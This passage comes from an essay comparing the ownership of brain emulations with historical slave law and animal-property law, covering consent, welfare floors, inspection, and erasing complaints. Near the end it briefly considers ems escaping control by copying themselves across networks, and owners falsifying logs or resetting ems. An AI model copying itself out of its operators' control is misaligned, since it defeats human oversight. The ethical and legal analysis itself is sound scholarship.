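An owned emulation differs from those servants in ways that mostly make matters worse. It cannot leave, so the complaint about ownership applies again. It also has the desires of the person whose brain the company scanned, and a company that wants a pure servant has to remove them. Bales leaves brainwashing aside as a separate issue, but one of Mele's examples fits this case well. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is less industrious but is thriving in her own way. The dean then hypnotises Beth into a psychological twin of Ann. The two women now want the same things, but most people would say that only Ann governs herself.

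The non-existence defence fails here too. A company that edits an emulation of Beth could instead have run her with her own wishes intact. After a small edit, she is the same person and has lost something she cared about. If the edit is so large that she counts as someone new, the company has replaced one person with another, which is not obviously better.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate how the editing might go by imagining a company that builds an emulation called Emma to be safe and useful. Whenever she has an unwanted thought, an automated process makes her feel stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having it. The company erases her memory after tests and tries again. Eventually she holds the desired values deeply, feels they are her own, and has a strong aversion to reflecting on them. That aversion would make the values very hard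 to shed, which is Mele's test. This stage alone lasts about ten million years of her experience, in just under two years of real time. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning minds like hers.

The company made Emma by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. At first the result was too incoherent to have beliefs or desires, so the earliest adjustments did not override anybody's wishes, but the later ones did. A faithful emulation of one person would have wishes from the start, so even the earliest adjustments would override them. Editing an emulation would also make its testimony worthless as evidence. South Carolina kept slaves from testifying against their owners, but a company could let Emma testify freely because it would already have decided what she thought.

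Choosing whom to copy, without editing the copy, is harder to condemn. Suppose a company scans a man who loves his job, has few other interests and is glad to have copies of himself do more of it. His desires grew out of an ordinary life, so Bales's complaint about manufactured desires hardly applies to the copy. The problem arises if the copy changes his mind. Bradley and Saad describe owners who return Emma to earlier states when she becomes less productive, and who prefer her for office work when she believes she has just had a nap and a nice vacation. A company could do the same to a copy who was tiring of the work, restarting him each time from a morning when he was keen.

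The man's consent before the scan does not settle the matter. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all future use of it. The man here does not even give up his own freedom, since he goes home, perhaps with a fee, and the copy does the work. He is rather like the couple in Kavka's example. Unlike a child sold by its parents, the copy remembers agreeing, and it may be happy to keep the bargain. The company could find out by asking the copy once it was awake and again from time to time, provided that the company accepted a refusal, which would mean giving up an owner's power to keep a worker who wants to leave.

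## What the cases share, and how far they carry over to emulations

The table mostly gives the rules as written. "None by right" means an enslaved person had no legal claim to leave, though an owner might still choose to free them.

| Regime | Floor | Who could complain | Whose testimony counted | Who inspected | Penalty | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados, 1661 | Yearly clothes | Nobody | Slaves', when it protected an owner | Nobody | Sugar fine for wilful killing, nothing for missing clothes | None by right |
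| France, 1685 | Weekly food, two outfits, Sundays off, no torture | The slave, to the king's attorney | Slaves', but only as a lead for the judges | Nobody | Prosecution, sometimes confiscation | None by right |
| France, 1840–48 | Food, limits on hours and lashes | The slave, to magistrates | Magistrates' findings, which planters helped to judge until 1847 | Touring magistrates | Fines, later prison | Purchase, from 1845 |
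| South Carolina, 1740 | "Sufficient" food and clothes, 15-hour day, no maiming | Anyone, on the slave's behalf | White people's, and the owner's own oath | Nobody | Fines; death for murder from 1821 | None by right |
| North Carolina, after 1829 | No killing | The prosecutor | White people's | Nobody | Death | None by right |
| Cuba, to 1886 | Limits on cruelty; food, hours and lashes from 1842 | The slave, through the síndico or another official | Slaves' and free people's | Nobody in practice | Forced sale | Purchase at a fixed price, change of owner |
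| Leeward Islands, 1798 | Weekly food, a doctor, no "cruel" whipping | Informers, often for the fine | Free people's | Coroner, after some sudden deaths | Fines; murder trial as if the victim were free | None by right |
| Trinidad, 1824 | 25 lashes, none for women, Sundays off | The slave, to the Protector | Registered slaves', with exceptions | The Protector, from managers' records | Fines, prison, loss of slaves | Purchase at a valuation |
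| Slave hiring, Virginia | Food, clothes and care, by contract or custom | The owner | White people's | The owner, at the end of the year | Damages, paid to the owner | Return to the owner |
| Convict leasing | Prison rules, mostly weak | Some prisoners | Varied by state | State inspectors, often useless | Fines for escapes, little for deaths | End of the sentence |

The most detailed minimum standards were not the best enforced. The Leeward act specified how often a doctor had to visit, yet a jury applying it acquitted Edward Huggins over the floggings in the Nevis market. Courts did convict owners of killing if free people had seen it and would testify. In Cuban towns, many enslaved people used their right to buy their freedom. Alabama's state prisoners died less often than its county prisoners once a conscientious inspector was visiting the mines. In the last three examples, somebody outside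 the owner's control had both the evidence and a reason to use it.

That was not always enough. Investigators saw what Nicolas Lejeune had done and the governor wanted him convicted, but the judges let him go. Ration rules seem to have been the hardest to enforce anywhere, probably because a missing pound of fish, unlike a flogging, leaves no marks. Ten regimes are too few to separate these causes properly, especially since colonies borrowed laws from each other.

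### Francione's argument from slave law

Gary Francione, an American law professor and animal rights advocate, thinks ownership itself is the obstacle to protecting animals. In *Animals as Property* (1996), he argues that laws against "unnecessary" suffering only appear to weigh an animal's interests against its owner's. A court accepts the eating of beef without asking whether anyone needs it, checks whether castrating cattle is normal farming practice, and assumes that farmers would not damage their own animals without reason. The law therefore punishes only pointless harm, which also wastes the owner's property.

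In a later presentation, also called *Animals as Property*, Francione states this in a form that can be tested against history. He writes that the care the law requires "rarely rises above" what a rational owner would provide anyway to use the animal efficiently. His example in *Some brief comments on animal rights* (2020) is the 1958 American law requiring slaughterhouses to stun large animals before killing them. A conscious steer hanging upside down injures workers and spoils meat, and Congress listed safer work and better products among its reasons for the law. The law does not cover birds, which are about 95% of the animals Americans slaughter for food. Francione attributes this exclusion to the low economic value of each bird.

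Francione says that the regulation of slavery failed for the same reason. Under the care formula, *c* < *d* × *L*, an owner benefits financially from providing care only if it costs less than the loss it prevents. He claims that the law seldom requires care that does not meet this condition.

Some of the slave codes fit his account very well. South Carolina allowed a fifteen-hour day even though, according to O'Neall, few masters asked for more than twelve. During the harvest, most of the Leeward Islands let owners cut rations, and Cuba let sugar planters demand sixteen hours of work a day. Both laws relaxed their requirements in the weeks when obeying them would have cost owners the most.

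In *Rights of Slaves and Other Owned-Animals*, the legal historian Alan Watson (1997) supports Francione's view with evidence from Rome. In the second century the emperor Antoninus Pius ruled that when slaves fled to his statue to escape a cruel master, the governor was to have them sold to someone else if he believed them. The master kept the price and could buy another slave. The reason given was that the state had an interest in people not abusing their property. Two centuries later, emperors ordered judges to burn slaves who accused their masters of anything except high treason. Watson concludes that the law cannot adequately protect a being it treats as property.

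Other cases are harder for Francione to explain. The Code Noir made masters feed incurably ill slaves, which no profit-seeking owner would do unprompted, since he could expect no more work from them. In *Fairchild v. Bell*, South Carolina's judges held an owner liable for the cost of treating a slave he had abandoned. Francione could answer that such rules suited owners as a group, because they did not want other people's abandoned slaves begging or stealing. He may be right, but this is a different claim, and it can explain almost any law that owners voted for.

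The hanging of Arthur Hodge is weak evidence against Francione's view, because Francione expects the law to punish pointless harm, and killing a man over a mango benefited nobody. Trinidad's ban on flogging women is a better counterexample, because managers used the whip to get work done, and Jamaica's assembly refused to give it up. Francione distinguishes this kind of ban from a rule that only regulates use. A ban recognises an interest that the owner cannot trade away for profit, and he sees it as a first step towards ending property status. In practice, managers under the Protectors often replaced the whip with the stocks and solitary confinement.

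In most of the freedom appeals from seventeenth-century Havana, a lower court had already ruled for the slave. Appeals alone cannot give a success rate, but these are hard to reconcile with a general rule that the owner wins. In North America, by contrast, slaves almost always lost their conflicts with owners, according to Francione's 2010 essay on his book *Animals as Persons*.

Francione could reply that slaves usually paid for their freedom, so their owners got the price of a replacement. But Cuban owners fought hard against slaves' right to change masters, which they would hardly have done if it benefited them. He could also say that a woman who had paid off half her price was only half property, so her success in court proves his point. But that makes his theory almost impossible to refute, because any protection that works can then count as a reduction in ownership.

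He takes a stronger position in a 2016 post, *Animal Rights and Slavery/Rape Analogies*, writing that the owner must win in practically every conflict, "or else there is no institution of property in beings of that sort". Thomas Ruffin said much the same in *State v. Mann*. The Cuban case is evidence against both men's claim.

### Garner's reply

Garner (2002), in *Political Ideology and the Legal Status of Animals*, offers a different explanation. Animals are property in both Britain and the United States, so property status cannot explain why British law protects them better. Britain had banned veal crates and sow stalls, for example, when the United States had no federal law on how farmers kept their animals. Garner attributes the difference to public opinion, the strength of the industries that use animals, and an American reluctance to interfere with what people do with their property.

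He also thinks that ending ownership would not be enough, since nobody owns most wild animals and people exploit them anyway. Convict leasing supports this view. Nobody owned the prisoners, and they seem to have died faster than slaves doing the same kinds of work.

Evidence from the British colonies also supports Garner, at least on paper. Slaves were property in both Trinidad and Jamaica, but London could impose a Protector on Trinidad, while Jamaica had an elected assembly of planters. The weakness in Garner's argument is that ownership affects politics. Planters had votes and money because they owned people, and the people they owned had neither. Garner accepts that animals cannot have full rights while they are property, but he hopes that legislators can gradually restrict owners until the status hardly matters. Neither Britain nor France ended slavery that way, and both needed an act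 of abolition.

Francione seems mostly right about food and work on the estates, and wrong about what legislators were willing to write into law. He also underrates the right to leave, which worked for some people while they were still legally property. How much of this would apply to emulations depends on whether emulations change the owner's interests or the available evidence. Bostrom and Shulman warn that rules made for humans will not always suit digital minds.

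### When a replacement costs almost nothing

Copying changes *L*, the loss to the owner if the worker breaks down or dies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a day's rest costs a firm $100 in hardware and lost work, and lowers an em's chance of breaking down over the next month by two percentage points.

| What the firm would have to replace | *L* | *d* × *L* | Worth $100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An em with no backup and years of knowledge about its clients | $50,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
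| An em last saved a month ago | $3,000 | $60 | No |
| An em saved last night | $100 | $2 | No |

Giving an em rest is profitable only if the firm stands to lose more than $5,000. A firm can keep its potential loss well below that by backing up its ems every night, which protects its investment but doesn't help a tired em. Cuban planters could neglect enslaved people while slave ships kept arriving, but each replacement still cost them hundreds of pesos.

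The formula allows for rest that improves work by more than it costs the owner, because then *c* is negative and *L* does not matter. But a firm could also get a rested worker by restarting an em from a copy saved when it was rested. Copying is clearly bad for ems in this respect, and it makes Francione's claim more plausible for them than it was for slaves. If owners have less reason to take care of a worker, a legal minimum that only reflects their self-interest will be lower.

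Hanson expects most ems to be copies that are deleted after a short task. Some of these, which he calls spurs, might last only a couple of hours of their own time, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. A law that guarantees one day off in seven would never apply to a spur, and it may not need to, since a copy that starts fresh and works for two hours is not overworked. A spur might care much more about whether it had agreed to be deleted.

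Copying could also help. An enslaved woman in Havana had to explain herself to a síndico who might own slaves. An owned em could have a free copy of the same person as its advocate, who would know what the work was like. If a company ran a thousand near-identical copies, a court that ruled for one of them would find it hard to rule against the rest.

### Records that the owner keeps

A computer could record everything that happened to an em, including changes in its simulated brain. A full log would supply the kind of evidence whose absence defeated so many prosecutions for abusing enslaved people. With such a record, prosecutors would not have needed a white neighbour or an overseer willing to testify about what had been done to Lydia or Mira. This could be ems' biggest advantage over enslaved people.

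The log would be on the owner's machine, where the owner could falsify it. In Trinidad a court could compare the manager's records with fresh marks on a slave's body, but an em might have no lasting marks, or its owner might remove them. One partial remedy is to make the owner send a regulator a fingerprint of each log as it is written, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log later. This would not catch a log that was false from the start, or a copy running on a machine the regulator didn't know about.

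Complete records would also make it harder for ems to complain. The fourteen people who went to Le Cap about Lejeune had to leave his estate without being stopped. An owner who could read every conversation between ems, and perhaps every thought, would know about such a plan before anyone left. So it matters who can read the log as well as who stores it, and a law that only required more logging could leave ems worse off.

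### Centuries between inspections

Hanson thinks most ems would run at roughly a thousand times human speed. The three inspections a year that the Spanish king ordered in 1789 would then leave an em with over 300 years of experience between visits. The two days that a Trinidad manager had to record a flogging would be more than five years for an em. Lucile spent twenty-two months in a cell in Guadeloupe. An em could experience the same length of confinement in about sixteen hours, overnight, after the inspector had left.

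Any welfare floor would therefore have to count time as the em experiences it, and inspectors would have to be software running at similar speeds, as Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspectors could. Human courts would still be too slow. Valentina's dispute over her price lasted two years in Havana. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience that as two thousand years, and would have to keep working throughout.

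A judge could order the owner to pause the em until the case was over, so that the em experienced no delay. No court could have done this for Valentina. But an owner could also pause a troublesome em and never restart it, so a paused claimant would need someone outside the company to press the case.

### Erasing the complaint

Lejeune threatened to kill anyone who reported him, but killing fourteen people would have cost him a lot of money and left fourteen bodies. An em's owner could delete it for almost nothing, or restore it to a state from before it decided to complain. The owner would probably prefer to restore it, because the em would go back to work without knowing it had ever objected. This is probably the most dangerous of the differences for a system that depends on complaints.

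South Carolina kept slaves' evidence out of court, but the slaves still remembered what had happened and could tell each other. An em restored from an earlier copy would not remember. A complaints procedure would therefore have to begin by saving a copy of the complainant somewhere the owner could not reach, much as clerks in Berbice wrote down a person's statement before hearing the manager. Unlike a written statement, the saved copy could be run, so someone would have to decide whether to run it and who would pay for the hardware.

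It is also unclear whether deleting an em would count as killing it. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people working on the long-term preservation of bodies and brains, mentions a view that personal identity consists mainly in memories. On that view, making and deleting extra copies might be permissible in some cases if the memories survive. Deleting a copy to erase a complaint would still be wrong under this fairly relaxed standard, because the owner's purpose is to get rid of the memories. But a company might be allowed to end a spur whose few hours of memory had been passed on to another copy. A law for ems would therefore have to define death before drawing a line there, which the Southern courts did not have to do because everyone knew what death was.

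Saved copies could also do some good. Prosper's death was final, but a court could order a company to restore an em it had wrongly deleted. If the em had been tortured, the court might offer it a return to an earlier state, though it would lose its memory of everything since.

### Without flight or revolt

Enslaved people constrained their owners by running away and rebelling, and fear of both helped produce protective laws. Watson thinks Antoninus Pius was worried about revolt, as French officials later were. A government with nothing to fear from ems would lack that motive and would have to act out of sympathy or principle.

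An em could not escape by walking to a place like New Amsterdam, because it could run only where someone gave it hardware. Its owner could also end a rebellion by switching off the ems involved. Owners might choose to copy the docile people whom Caplan described on Econlib, which would make the number of complaints a poor measure of how well a company treated its ems.

Ems might still be able to escape, however. An em with access to a network might copy itself to another machine within minutes, and a sympathetic engineer could carry one out on a disk. In the formula, *L* would be tiny for a death but enormous for an escape, because a thief or a competitor could run the escaped copy a million times. Alabama's mining companies had much the same incentives with their convicts. Owners of ems would probably spend heavily on security, which would also keep inspectors and advocates out. Ems that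 ran a power grid or a bank might have considerable leverage even without escaping, if their owner had no reliable older copy ready to take over.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests design rules that would partly replace these checks. A sentient digital mind would have to be able to state its interests accurately, refuse a task for good reasons, and say that it wanted to leave its situation. These protections are better than those in the Code Noir, especially the power to refuse. But unless somebody had to act on an em's request to leave, the em would be about as dependent on officials as a slave who went to the king's attorney.

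### Chesterman's objection

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman objects to comparing AI with slaves. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a draft book chapter on whether AI systems should be legal persons, he writes that equating AI with oppressed humans "risks trivializing the moral achievement of human rights". He thinks the comparison confuses sentience with simulation. People see a face or hear a fluent voice and assume that someone is there, but in his view today's machines only imitate suffering. He mentions Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017. He also criticizes proposals to use the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could manage for his master, as a model for AI that does business, because he thinks long-discarded slave law is not the strongest basis for a new rule.

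This objection is reasonable against chatbots but much weaker against an em of an actual person, which would reproduce the workings of a brain and not just its words. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that even this would not prove that the em was conscious. But the question would at least be serious. Chesterman allows that if machines ever did show consciousness and emotion, refusing to recognise them might repeat earlier exclusions.

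His account of those exclusions is too hopeful. He says the history of emancipation shows that lawmakers extend legal protection to more groups when they face undeniable moral evidence. But the Barbados assembly accepted that slaves were human 172 years before Parliament abolished slavery. Lawmakers who waited for proof that ems were conscious could easily get it and still delay protecting them.

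Recognising an em as a legal person might not free it either. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. A corporation is a person because the law makes it one, whereas a human being is already a person, and the law recognises this by giving her a legal identity. Under international law, that identity brings the right to life and freedom from slavery. People buy and sell corporations, so an em with only a corporation's kind of personhood could sign contracts and still have an owner.

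Legal identity normally begins with a birth certificate and ends with a death certificate. An em of a dead woman would remember being born, but her legal identity would already have ended. *Replication Ethics* adds that even a conscious em need not be the same person as the one whose brain was copied. Roman law faced a somewhat similar problem when an enemy captured a citizen. Watson explains that the captive became a slave abroad, and if he came home, his property rights revived but his marriage usually did not. If he died in captivity, the courts carried out his will as if he had died when he was captured. The Romans could treat a captive's rights as suspended because there was only one of him, whereas several copies of an em might claim the same property.

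These puzzles make it harder to say what an em is owed because of its former life, but they do not make owning one more acceptable, since even a new person with copied memories would still be a person.

### More than a labour regime

A second objection is that slavery in the Americas was a racial order, and that comparing it with the ownership of software leaves out most of what was done to Black people. Slave status passed from mother to child, and racial rules also applied to people who were not slaves. South Carolina barred free Black people from testifying against whites, and after abolition Southern courts supplied the coal mines with Black prisoners such as John Clarke.

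Watson treats race as important in its own right. He thinks slaves had fewer rights in English-speaking America than in Rome because American owners believed in a natural gulf between themselves and their slaves, while Romans knew that any of them might be captured and enslaved. Watson quotes Judge Pearson's opinion in an 1849 North Carolina case, *State v. Caesar*. Pearson, who was trying to be humane, argued that a slave who killed a white man for beating another slave was guilty only of manslaughter. But he also wrote that because slaves were used to humiliation, a slave who killed in return for a slight blow was a murderer, although a white man who did the same would not be.

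Francione has faced a similar complaint about animals. He answers that he is comparing the laws of ownership, not anyone's experience, and he objects to campaigners who put pictures of lynchings next to pictures of slaughterhouses. This is a good distinction, but it does not completely answer the complaint, because in the American South the laws themselves were racial, as with the rule that barred witnesses from testifying because of their race.

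The objection holds against anyone who says that an owned em would be in the same position as an enslaved African. An em would not have that history behind it, and the families of some people alive today do. The objection has less force against using slave law only to find out whether owners obey rules about food or punishment. Watson's point about race may even make the outlook for ems worse. The deep difference that planters imagined between themselves and their slaves did not exist, but the difference between a human and a program would be partly real, and lawmakers in several states have already voted to treat machines as separate from humans.

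It also matters whom a company copies, because some ems could be copies of people whose ancestors were enslaved under these codes. If a company owned such an em and the em compared its position to slavery, it would be hard to accuse it of trivialising the subject.
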